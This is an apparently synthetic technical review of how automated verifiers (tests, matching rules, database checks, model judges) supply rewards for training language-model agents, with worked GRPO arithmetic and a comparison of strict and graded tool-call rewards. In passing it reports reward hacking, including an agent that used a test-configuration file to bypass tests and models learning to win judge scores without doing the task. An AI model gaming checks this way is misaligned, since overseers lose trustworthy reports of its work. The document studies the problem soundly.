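# Automated verifiers as stand-ins for user intent in training language-model agents

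## How an automated verdict becomes a training reward

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software by running commands, editing files or calling an application's functions. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is a *run* (the literature also uses "rollout" and "trajectory").

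People cannot score runs as fast as training requires. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding-agent training at Amazon used 3.1 million isolated test environments in two weeks. Developers therefore use a *verifier*, a program or model that automatically decides whether a result counts as success. Its output for one run is the *verdict*, usually pass (1) or fail (0).

Reinforcement learning on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. Earlier training had relied on a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is, and *Tulu 3* replaced it with a fixed function. For school mathematics problems, the function extracted the final number from the model's answer and compared it with the known one. It gave a reward of 10 for a match and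 0 otherwise. The report left more complex verifiers, which agents need, to future work.

A verifier is supposed to check an agent's work against *user intent*, which is what the person who set the task wanted, including what they did not write down. No program can read that intent directly. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of the Qwen language models, calls every verifier "only a proxy for human intent, never the intent itself".

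### One request in five stages

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent that the monthly sales export crashes whenever a customer has no postcode, and asks for a fix. Before this request can change a model, it passes through five stages, and something can go wrong at each: what the owner wants, the written task, the verifier, the verdict from a sandbox, and the update.

The owner needs every sale in the file because her accountant adds up the totals, but she does not care whether a missing postcode shows as an empty cell or a dash. Her message mentions none of this. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between an informal request and precise program behaviour the intent gap, and observes that only the user can confirm that a specification is right. Even the owner may be unable to list her expectations in advance. The Qwen Team point out that people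 often notice what they left out only when a bad result exposes it. For the owner, a sales file with missing customers would be such a result.

To train an agent on a request, developers need to put it into a fixed task format. Yan and colleagues describe a coding task as an issue text, a repository at a specified commit (a saved version of the code), an image of the software environment, and tests. Many such tasks come from old pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub. The Qwen Team's pipeline splits a merged change into the part that repairs the code, which becomes the *reference solution*, and the part that adds tests. It then restores the repository to its broken state. The resulting task leaves out the discussion around the change. The team found some instructions that were only a few words long and others that pointed to private Slack conversations no agent could open.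 If the shop owner explained over the phone that no sale may go missing, the written task will not include that requirement.

The verifier for such a task is usually a set of tests in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the broken code and should pass after the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should still pass afterward. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a coding model, describes a reward whose main part the agent earns only if every test in both groups passes. Developers can also check the tests themselves, as the Qwen Team does by requiring them to fail on the broken repository and pass with the reference solution. This check catches tests that do not run or that give the same result on broken and fixed code, but the team warns that it does not show that the tests match the request.

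If the export test checks only that the export finishes, a patch that skips every customer without a postcode will pass. Suppose the test instead requires the exported file to match the reference solution's file exactly, and that file has an empty cell where a postcode is missing. A patch that writes a dash there will fail, even though the owner would have been happy with it.

The agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated container. When it stops, the training software extracts its patch, applies it in a second sandbox and runs the tests there to produce the verdict. Yan and colleagues describe this procedure, as does *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a paper on a production coding agent. At Amazon, the software also leaves test-configuration files out of the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Faults in the sandbox can also change the verdict. Of 500 reference patches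 from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, Yan and colleagues found 15 that received different verdicts under different execution conditions, although the code was the same. For 11 of them, this happened when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists similar faults, such as a grader that needs network access or a repository that did not finish building, and recommends reporting them as setup failures. If the software records a zero instead, a correct repair of the sales export counts as a failure because a package did not download.

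In the last stage, the training algorithm turns the verdict into a reward and uses it to update the model. The reward is a single number for everything the agent did, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5* report mentions tasks that take around 200 turns. An agent may find the faulty line at once and then ruin the patch with a careless edit. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called *credit assignment*, and the basic method, described below, does not attempt it.

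### Four kinds of verifier

Software tests, as in the shop example, execute the agent's code and compare its behaviour with what the test's author expected. They are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but the Qwen Team judges that they cover only a small part of what the user wants.

Matching compares the agent's output with a reference, which may be a final answer, as in *Tulu 3*, or a list of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to a function and must follow a *schema* that fixes names, fields and value types. *ToolRL* (2025) checks the format, then scores tool names, parameter names and parameter values against the reference calls. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses similar partial credit but also describes a strict variant that gives a reward of 1 only if every reference call matches in name and all arguments.

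Checks of saved application data examine the results of the agent's actions, regardless of the steps it took. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the database at the end of the conversation with the changes a correct agent would have made, and looks for required strings in the agent's messages. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that many different runs can therefore be correct. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, splits correctness for these checks into two conditions, that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed.

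A model judge is a language model used as a verifier, usually with a written list of criteria. Developers use one for qualities that tests can't check, such as the look of a web page. The Qwen Team had one judge click through the finished page in a live browser. A judge can check more of what the user wants than a test can, but a model in training can also learn to get high scores from the judge without doing what the user wants.

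Real systems combine different kinds of verifiers. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5* report describes a reward that relies mainly on tests but also uses a model judge to assess how the agent worked, such as whether it reran the relevant tests after a fix.

### False passes and false fails

A *false pass* is a pass for a result the user would reject, such as the export that silently drops customers. A *false fail* is a fail for a result the user would accept, such as the export with a dash. Most papers call these false positives and false negatives. False passes often come from tests that cover too little, and false fails from matching that is too literal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. An agent that exploits a flaw in the verifier to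 earn a false pass is *reward hacking*.

Each error has a rate, and the denominators are easy to mix up. Write $R^*$ for the verdict the user would give and $\tilde R$ for the verdict the verifier gives. Cai and colleagues define

$$\text{false-pass rate} = P(\tilde R = 1 \mid R^* = 0), \qquad \text{false-fail rate} = P(\tilde R = 0 \mid R^* = 1).$$

So the false-pass rate is a share of all unacceptable results, not of all passes, and the share of passes that are wrong can be much larger. Suppose the owner would accept 20 of 100 runs at the export task and reject the other 80. If the verifier passes 8 of the 80 and fails 5 of the 20, its false-pass rate is 10% and its false-fail rate is 25%. A 10% false-pass rate may sound tolerable, but 8 of the 23 rewarded runs, more than a third, did not do what the owner wanted.

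Published work sometimes confuses the share of fails that are wrong with the false-fail rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker fails. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. They put this figure under the heading of false negatives, but it is a share of fails. The checker's false-fail rate could be much higher or lower, depending on how many correct answers it passed. (In the export example, only 5 of 77 fails are wrong, about 6%, although the false-fail rate is 25%.) The argument that wrong verdicts mostly slow training down relies largely on Youden's J, a single number that combines the false-fail and false-pass rates.

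Measuring these rates requires knowing the right verdict. A calculator can supply it for sums, but only the owner can supply it for the sales export. Researchers who want to measure the rates on agent tasks therefore have to rely on human review or an independent check of the outcome.

### From eight verdicts to one update

The method that most of this literature builds on is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network next to the model, often of comparable size, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point. GRPO drops that network and uses the model's other attempts at the same task as the yardstick. One round goes like this:

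1. The current model makes a group of $G$ separate runs at one task.
2. The verifier gives each run $i$ a reward $r_i$, here 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes the mean and the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Each run receives an *advantage*, which expresses how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

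5. The algorithm makes the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) of runs with a positive advantage more likely, and those of runs with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a fixed reference copy.

Suppose the agent attempts the export task eight times, four runs pass, and all eight verdicts are correct. The mean reward is $4/8 = 0.5$. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing run $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and each failing run $(0 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1$. Training then makes the four good repairs more likely and the four bad ones less likely, with equal weight.

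The force depends on how rare success is. For pass/fail rewards with a share $p$ of passes, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives advantages of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a pass and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a fail. If only one run in eight passes, it gets about $+2.65$ and the other seven get about $-0.38$ each. A lone pass on a hard task is thus the most influential verdict in its group, which is uncomfortable if that pass happens to be the false one. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they compute the standard deviation, a difference that *SPPO* (2026) spells out. In the four-of-eight case the advantages then come to about $\pm 0.94$.)

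If all eight runs receive the same verdict, every reward equals the mean, so the task contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds no matter how many of those runs were wrong. Because each run's advantage depends on the whole group, one wrong verdict also shifts the advantages of the runs that the verifier judged correctly.

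The basic method gives every token of a run the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* applied it to written solutions of mathematics problems, but an agent's run usually contains a greater mix of helpful and unhelpful steps. One of the four passing runs may have spent ten commands searching the wrong folder before it found the export code, and each of those commands gets $+1$. One of the failing runs may have located the bug with its second command, and that command gets $-1$. These errors can average out over many groups, because useful commands should turn up more often in passing runs, but researchers disagree about how well this works on long tasks. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that scores each reasoning step, because one reward at the end may not be enough for complex problems.

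### The same error in a benchmark and in training

A verifier's verdicts can be added up into a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, or used as rewards in training. Often the same code serves both purposes. Abrich notes that the tests in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, also supply training rewards, and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* deliberately uses one scoring function for both.

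A verifier's error does different damage in a benchmark than in training. If the loose export test is one of 500 tasks in a benchmark, an agent that drops customers scores 0.2 percentage points too high. The error doesn't change the agent, and anyone who finds it can correct the results table afterwards. If the same test supplies the reward, the training algorithm makes dropping customers more likely whenever some other run in the group fails. The next group may then contain more runs that drop customers, which earn more false passes.

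The damage in training can also be smaller than the benchmark error suggests. If no run ever drops customers, the loose test does no harm. A reward can also be neutral toward an error. Abrich found AppWorld tests that pass a run which sends a payment request twice. Because that run earns the same maximum reward as the correct run, training on those verdicts alone would neither discourage nor encourage the duplicate request.

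Most published audits count a verifier's wrong verdicts on a fixed benchmark of tasks and results, without training a model. Such a count is good evidence that the verifier has a flaw, but much weaker evidence of what a model would learn from it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) explains why by separating random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur regardless of what the model wrote, so their rate stays constant during training. Systematic errors depend on the content of the task and the output, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid them, and the rate measured in the audit then no longer applies. Egashira and colleagues know of little work on systematic errors in training.

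### Where the views part

Researchers accept that verifiers make mistakes but disagree about what to fix. Some keep the rules strict and accept that some valid results will fail, an approach similar to that of *Tulu 3*, which found that adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward seemed to introduce noise. Cai and colleagues accept a noisy verifier and correct for its error rates in the training update. Others would repair the sandbox before changing anything else, or use a model judge that can recognise valid results the rules don't cover. Another line of work, which includes *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), tries to credit separate steps instead of assigning a single advantage to the whole run. A developer can combine several of these approaches. *KAT-Coder-V2.5*, for example, repaired its sandboxes, added a model judge, and chose PPO over GRPO to get finer credit assignment.

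## The case for strict rules, and the correct tool calls they reject

One response to unreliable verifiers is to keep them as simple as possible. For tool calls, the verifier can be a fixed rule that compares the agent's call with a reference call. Such a rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same call. The comparison also excludes anything the agent writes outside the call. An agent may learn to write explanations that raise its score from a model judge, but it cannot use them to get a wrong order number past a fixed rule.

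Strict tool-call rewards build on earlier results in mathematics, such as the fixed answer check in *Tulu 3*. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was trained in a similar way. It earned a reward when its final answer matched the known one in the required format, and it had to work out the intermediate steps itself. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied this method to tool calls in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. They argue that people can interpret a rule-based reward, and that it doesn't require collecting examples of good reasoning because it checks only the format and the call.

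Matching also works without a running application. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of simulated environments among the main obstacles to training. The researchers built 20 simulated services with 343 functions so that agents could train on live calls, but they still score the calls with a program. They contrast this with a concurrent project that uses a 235-billion-parameter language model as its judge.

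### How a rule scores one call

Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to refund $20 on order 123. The application offers a function, `refund_order`, with three arguments: the order number, the amount, and whether to email the customer. If a call leaves out the last argument, the application sends the email anyway. The reference call is

`refund_order(order_id=123, amount=20, notify=true)`

The rule of Zhang and colleagues works like this:

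1. It checks the format: the reasoning must stand between one pair of tags and the call between another.
2. It parses the call into a dictionary, a data structure that pairs names with values.
3. It compares the function name with the one in the reference call.
4. It compares every argument name and value.

Writing $a$ for the agent's call and $a^*$ for the reference call, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the format is correct and } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

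The parsing step already prevents one kind of false fail. The order of keys in a dictionary doesn't matter, so a call that puts `amount` before `order_id` still passes. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a reference text token by token, would penalise the same call. Zhang and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage of their method.

Some calls that do what the owner asked still earn 0 because of other harmless differences. If the agent writes `"123"` in quotation marks, the parser produces text instead of a number, and the two are unequal even if the shop's software accepts both. If the agent leaves out `notify`, the customer gets the same refund and email, but the call has two arguments where the reference has three.

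The quality of the reference calls also matters, because language models generated the datasets they come from. Zhang and colleagues kept 8,183 of the 10,500 single-turn examples in one dataset after discarding those with unavailable tools or malformed calls. This filter can't detect when a well-formed reference is only one of several acceptable calls.

### Normalising arguments before the comparison

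The most direct fix is to convert equivalent arguments to one form before comparing them. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) does this for the airline tasks of *τ-bench*, where an agent looks up and changes reservations. Its comparison function sorts lists of dictionaries, turns numeric text into numbers (so `"123"` equals 123), drops empty values, and compares what remains level by level. The refund call without `notify` would still not match, because the missing value is `true`, not empty. To accept that call, the rule would have to fill in default values from the refund tool's schema.

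Modecrua and colleagues write that their comparison "eliminates 23.5% of false positives". They seem to use "positive" to mean a reported mismatch, so the figure would refer to false fails. Normalising can't eliminate false passes, because calls that were equal before it are still equal afterwards. All their examples are also equivalent calls that a literal comparison treats as different.

The paper is less clear about what the 23.5% is a share of. In one passage the function removes 23.5% *of* false positives, and in another it removes "23.5% false positives", which could mean that 23.5% of some set of comparisons had gone wrong. The paper gives neither a count nor a denominator. The number is evidence that literal matching rejected a noticeable share of equivalent calls, but the paper doesn't support quoting it as a false-fail rate.

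The effect of the normalised comparison on training is also unknown. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it passed 68.0% of test conversations, against 62.0% for the previous version, but the new model also had a different prompt and trained for 430 steps instead of 60.

Normalisation can also cause errors. A rule that converts numeric text to numbers will treat the postcode 02139 as equal to 2139. A rule that drops empty values can't distinguish a call that clears a customer's delivery note from one that leaves it unchanged. Each conversion depends on the developer's guess about which differences matter to the application, and if that guess is wrong, a verifier that used to reject some correct calls will now accept some incorrect ones.

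### Partial credit

Another common remedy is to replace the pass/fail reward with a graded one. The argument in *ToolRL* is that a tool-using agent may have to choose several functions and fill in many parameters, and that a single bit says too little about where it went wrong. Its correctness reward is

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3 .$$

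Here $r_{\text{name}}$ is the number of function names that the agent's calls and the reference calls share, divided by the number of distinct names across both. For a single call, $r_{\text{param}}$ is the same ratio for argument names, and $r_{\text{value}}$ is the number of values that match. $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible sum. For the refund it is 5, with one point for the function name, one for the argument names and three for the values. A correct format adds 1, so the total reward lies between −3 and 4.

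Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, use a related score. They train two copies of one model, of which the first invents tasks with reference calls and the second solves them. A call by the second copy earns

$$s = 0.2\, s_{\text{name}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{key}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{val}} ,$$

where $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the right function, $s_{\text{key}}$ measures the agreement of the argument names (as an F1 score, which penalises both missing and surplus names), and $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of equal values among the arguments that both calls contain. Their comparison also converts numeric text into numbers, so it combines partial credit with normalisation.

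Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, go further and grade the values themselves. They define the similarity of a call $p$ to a reference call $g$ as

$$\operatorname{sim}(p,g) = \frac{\sum_{k} s(p_k, g_k)}{|\text{keys}(p) \cup \text{keys}(g)|} ,$$

where the sum runs over the argument names that both calls contain. Numbers must agree exactly. Text earns a score between 0 and 1 for the words it shares with the reference in the same order, a measure called ROUGE-L. The refund call without `notify` gets 2/3. Word overlap is a crude stand-in for meaning, though: a note that reads "customer does want a refund" scores about 0.91 against a reference that reads "customer does not want a refund".

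The table shows the refund's scores under three of the rewards. All the scores assume a correct format, and those in the first two columns also assume a comparison that distinguishes text from numbers. In the last row, the agent makes the serious mistake of calling `charge_order`, which takes the same arguments but bills the customer another $20.

| Agent's call | Zhang and colleagues (0 or 1) | *ToolRL* (−3 to 4) | Acikgoz and colleagues (0 to 1) |
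|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in a different order | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| `"123"` instead of 123 | 0 | 2.8 | 1 |
| `notify` left out | 0 | 2.4 | 0.94 |
| `charge_order` with the same arguments | 0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Partial credit gives harmless variants a higher score, but GRPO can cancel that benefit. Suppose that in a group of eight runs, four make the reference call, three write `"123"`, and one charges the customer. The all-or-nothing rule gives four ones and four zeros, so the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. Under the formula in *ToolRL*, four runs get 4 and four get 2.8. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation 0.6, so the advantages are again $+1$ and $-1$. Training discourages the quotation marks as much as the wrongful charge. With the comparison that converts numeric text, seven runs score 1 and only the charge scores 0.8. The seven then get about $+0.38$ each and the charge about $-2.65$,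 which is what the owner would want. In this group, the improvement comes entirely from converting numeric text.

The better argument for partial credit is that early in training, or on hard tasks, full matches may be too rare to learn from. If none of the eight runs matches the reference completely, an all-or-nothing rule scores them all zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A graded reward can still favour the runs that chose the right function.

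### Credit for the wrong tool and for needless calls

The last row of the table is also the main objection from advocates of strict rules. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that correct arguments are useless when the function is wrong, yet a reward that adds up the parts still gives credit for them. They illustrate this problem but do not measure how often it occurs in training. Pairing calls by function name before scoring them would avoid it.

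Liu and colleagues still give partial credit, but only to calls with the right function name. A call with the wrong name earns 0. The right name earns 0.4, and the right set of argument names earns another 0.3. The right values earn a final 0.3, but only if the argument names are also right. The refund without `notify` would get 0.4. This scheme removes the credit for `charge_order`, but it penalizes the omitted default more than the other graded rewards do.

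A reward can also pay for calls that nobody needed. If it counts only how many reference calls a run has covered, every additional call is another chance of a match and costs nothing. Abdelaziz and colleagues say that agents trained this way make too many calls. The gated reward has this weakness, since surplus calls neither earn nor lose anything under it. Ni and colleagues deal with the problem in the denominator of their reward:

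$$R_{\text{fc}} = \frac{\text{sum of similarities over matched calls}}{|P| + |G| - |P \cap G|} ,$$

where $P$ is the set of calls the agent made and $G$ the set of reference calls. An agent that makes the one correct refund call gets 1. If it adds a needless call, the denominator rises to $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$ and the reward falls to 0.5.

That penalty is harsh if the extra call was a sensible precaution, such as looking up the order before refunding it. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore allow one and a half times the number of reference calls, rounded up, before the penalty begins. A task with four reference calls permits six. They report that removing this adaptive budget lowered the aggregate score over three benchmarks by about 9 points. An all-or-nothing match of the full list of calls has no such tolerance, so an agent that checks the order first would fail.

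### Experiments on strict and graded rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule against partial credit by training a model with 7 billion parameters and measuring its accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of tool calls. The model reached 84.82% with the all-or-nothing reward, 83.74% when it also received 0.2 for a correct reasoning format, and 82.58% when it received a further 0.2 for the right function name. On the benchmark's real-world requests, the gap between the all-or-nothing reward and the version with both partial credits was wider, at 80.38% against 76.61%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strict reward's advantage to less reward hacking, since a model can collect partial credit for superficial features without producing a working call.

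However, the graded rewards in this experiment gave credit for the two easiest parts of the task and none for correct arguments. The result is a good reason to be wary of that kind of credit, but it is weak evidence about the reward in *ToolRL*, which depends mostly on arguments when a call has several. *ToolRL* reports that breaking the reward into finer parts made learning more stable and effective.

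Two later studies compared that reward with an all-or-nothing one, and each also tested a graded reward of its own. Ni and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate a larger one. Liu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model as Zhang and colleagues on 4,000 examples. The table gives accuracy in percent. API-Bank and ACEBench are also tool-call benchmarks. The rows for Liu and colleagues come from runs without their method for selecting training examples.

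| Study | Benchmark | All-or-nothing | Reward from *ToolRL* | Study's own graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | BFCL | 51.05 | 48.59 | 51.70 |
| Ni and colleagues | ACEBench | 35.70 | 40.50 | 53.00 |
| Liu and colleagues | BFCL | 53.91 | 57.73 | 59.62 |
| Liu and colleagues | API-Bank | 60.47 | 64.32 | 66.67 |

The all-or-nothing reward scores lowest in three of the four rows. In two of those, it left the model worse than before. The small model had scored 39.00% on ACEBench before reinforcement learning, and the 7-billion-parameter model had scored 62.48% on API-Bank without any of this training. Ni and colleagues attribute these poor results to the reward's harsh treatment of calls that work but differ in form.

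These results call for some caution because the people who ran the comparison also designed both winning rewards. The winner on ACEBench also combines partial credit, text similarity and a penalty for needless calls, so its 17-point lead over the all-or-nothing reward can't be attributed to any one of them. The amount of data may explain part of the conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who drew on a pool of nearly 70,000 examples. A model that sees that many tasks can still improve even if it learns nothing from some of them.

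Modecrua and colleagues examined whether the kinds of turns that earn partial credit are related to success. They had first set rewards for each turn of an airline conversation by intuition. Then, across 5,952 runs, they measured how often each kind of turn occurred in passing and failing runs. A run passed if the final database was correct.

| Kind of turn | Passing runs (%) | Failing runs (%) | First reward | Revised reward |
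|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference call | 68.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right function, some arguments right | 54.2 | 45.8 | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.5 or more |
| Lookup that changes nothing | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Change to the database not in the reference | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Error | 12.0 | 88.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The percentages seem to mix two bases. Three rows add up to about 100, as they would if each showed how one kind of turn divides between passing and failing runs. The other two add up to 69.7 and 3.6. The paper also reports that 98.5% of the unlisted database changes occur in failing runs, which is hard to reconcile with 1.0 and 2.6. The broad pattern is still informative. Exact matches are associated with success, while partly correct calls are only slightly more common in passing runs. Lookups are about equally common in passing and failing runs, so rewarding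 them reinforces behavior that does not distinguish good runs from bad ones.

The first set of rewards did badly. A 30-billion-parameter model that passed 58.0% of test conversations before training fell to 54.0%, whereas training on the final outcome alone brought it to 68.0%. That 14-point gap is easy to misread as the price of partial credit. By the authors' own estimate, 70% of it came from a lower learning rate. With the revised rewards and a changed way of calculating advantages, the model reached 69.5%, which is three more successes than outcome-only training in 200 simulated conversations. (Rewarding separate turns is also a form of credit assignment, a dispute of its own.)

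The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning on matched calls beats plain imitation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 5,518 training examples, reinforcement learning scored 83.24% on BFCL and supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning scored 82.71%. The later controlled study *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* compared the two methods on six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, supervised fine-tuning (in a variant that trains only a small set of added weights) was best in 15 of 18 settings. When they came from different datasets, the reinforcement learning method GRPO was best in 29 of 54, but its average lead over supervised fine-tuning was less than one point.

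This weakens the claim that rule-based rewards teach tool use better than examples do. It doesn't settle whether strict or graded rewards work better, because the GRPO runs used partial credit and the study reports no results for its all-or-nothing option. The same scoring function served as the training reward and the test. It converts numeric text and ignores capitalization, but any correct call it still rejects counts as a mistake in both. Even the 32-billion-parameter model matched the reference in only about a third of the cases from one dataset, and exact matching doesn't show how many of its other answers a user would have accepted.

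### Dependence on one schema

Training on a single call format can also leave a model unable to use other formats. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on calls written in JSON, a common data format, and then tested it on ACEBench, which expects calls written like Python code. Its score fell from 27.2% to 2.1% because it had learned the notation of the training data and could not switch. The model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, but a strict reward creates a similar pressure because it accepts only one way of writing each call.

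Developers counter this dependence by varying what the model sees. Abdelaziz and colleagues added three to eight unrelated functions to 40% of their generated conversations, and in 30% they removed the lists of permitted values from the schema, so that the model had to infer them from the descriptions. Liu and colleagues reused the *ToolRL* training set, with its 1,000 examples that disguise function names and can't be solved by memorising them. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, training on an even mixture of three datasets gave scores within 1 to 5 points of the best specialised model on every test. Models fine-tuned on one of those datasets alone averaged 64.8% on another, below the 73.7% that models achieved without fine-tuning.

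Variety of this kind helps a model work with unfamiliar functions, but it doesn't change the verifier. An agent that passes `"123"` to such a function still fails if the rule compares types literally. The developer then has to extend the normalisation or have a language model review the calls that the rule rejected.

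## The case that wrong verdicts mostly slow training

A developer can also leave an imperfect verifier as it is and rely on training to average out its mistakes. A model in training attempts many tasks many times. If correct attempts pass more often than incorrect ones, correct behaviour earns more reward over time, even though some verdicts are wrong. On this view, errors make training take longer, and a developer with enough compute can accept them.

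Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this argument into mathematics. They ask whether wrong verdicts change only the rate of learning or also its "fate", meaning the behaviour the model ends up with. Their answer depends on Youden's J, a measure that Youden introduced in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-fail rate} - \text{false-pass rate}.$$

The share of correct runs that pass is 1 minus the false-fail rate, so J is that share minus the share of incorrect runs that pass. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that passes runs at random has a J of 0, and so does one that passes every run. If J is below 0, incorrect runs pass more often than correct ones. The sales export verifier, with a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 25%, has a J of 0.65.

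### From J to the direction of learning

Take a verifier with a false-pass rate of 0.1 and a false-fail rate of 0.2, so that J is 0.7, and a task on which half of the agent's runs are correct. If the group is large enough for its averages to match the expected values, GRPO treats the verdicts as follows:

1. A correct run passes with probability 0.8 and an incorrect run with probability 0.1. Their average rewards differ by 0.7, which is J.
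2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from every run. The difference is still 0.7.
3. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Overall 45% of the runs pass, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55} \approx 0.497$, and the difference becomes $0.7/0.497 \approx 1.41$.

In general, if $q$ is the share of all runs that pass, the gap between the average advantages is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{incorrect}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)} .$$

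With a perfect verifier the gap in this example would be $1/0.5 = 2$. Learning therefore starts at about 70% of its clean speed.

Rad and colleagues then derive how the share of incorrect runs, written here as $b$, changes over time. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct run and one kind of incorrect run, it follows

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, b^2 (1-b)^2 ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model produces both kinds of run. So incorrect runs become rarer if J is above 0 and more common if J is below 0. At exactly 0 the verdicts push the model in no consistent direction.

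This holds even when most of the rewarded runs are wrong. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 runs at a hard task are correct. The same verifier passes 8 of them, along with 99 of the 990 incorrect ones, so more than nine in ten passes are false. Training still favours the correct behaviour, because it earns a reward 80% of the time and each kind of mistake earns one only 10% of the time. The price is speed, as the formula for the gap shows:

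| Share of runs that are correct | Gap with perfect verdicts | Gap with J = 0.7 | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.26 | 23% |

Rad and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. (Their formula has the ratio upside down, which would mean that errors speed up training, but their example shows what they meant.) The rule fits tasks that the model already solves about half the time, but it is too optimistic for hard tasks.

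Small groups add randomness that the formula leaves out. When all eight runs at a task are wrong, perfect verdicts have no effect on training. A verifier with a 10% false-pass rate, however, passes at least one of the eight in 57% of such groups, and a lone false pass has a large effect on the update. These false passes don't favour any particular mistake, so their effects should cancel out over many groups, but until then they make the updates less steady.

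The claim about the final result also depends on whether the developer keeps GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the reference copy. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull of the reference copy. Wrong verdicts weaken only the pull of the rewards, so the model settles closer to where it started, and its final accuracy is lower as well as its training slower.

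### Training on deliberately wrong verdicts

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems with tests and randomly flipped the test verdicts at rates chosen in advance. Each group had eight runs, and the drift penalty was off. They repeated the training five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps each time. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt after training. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

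| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Problems solved (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6 | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4 | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 | −12.6 |

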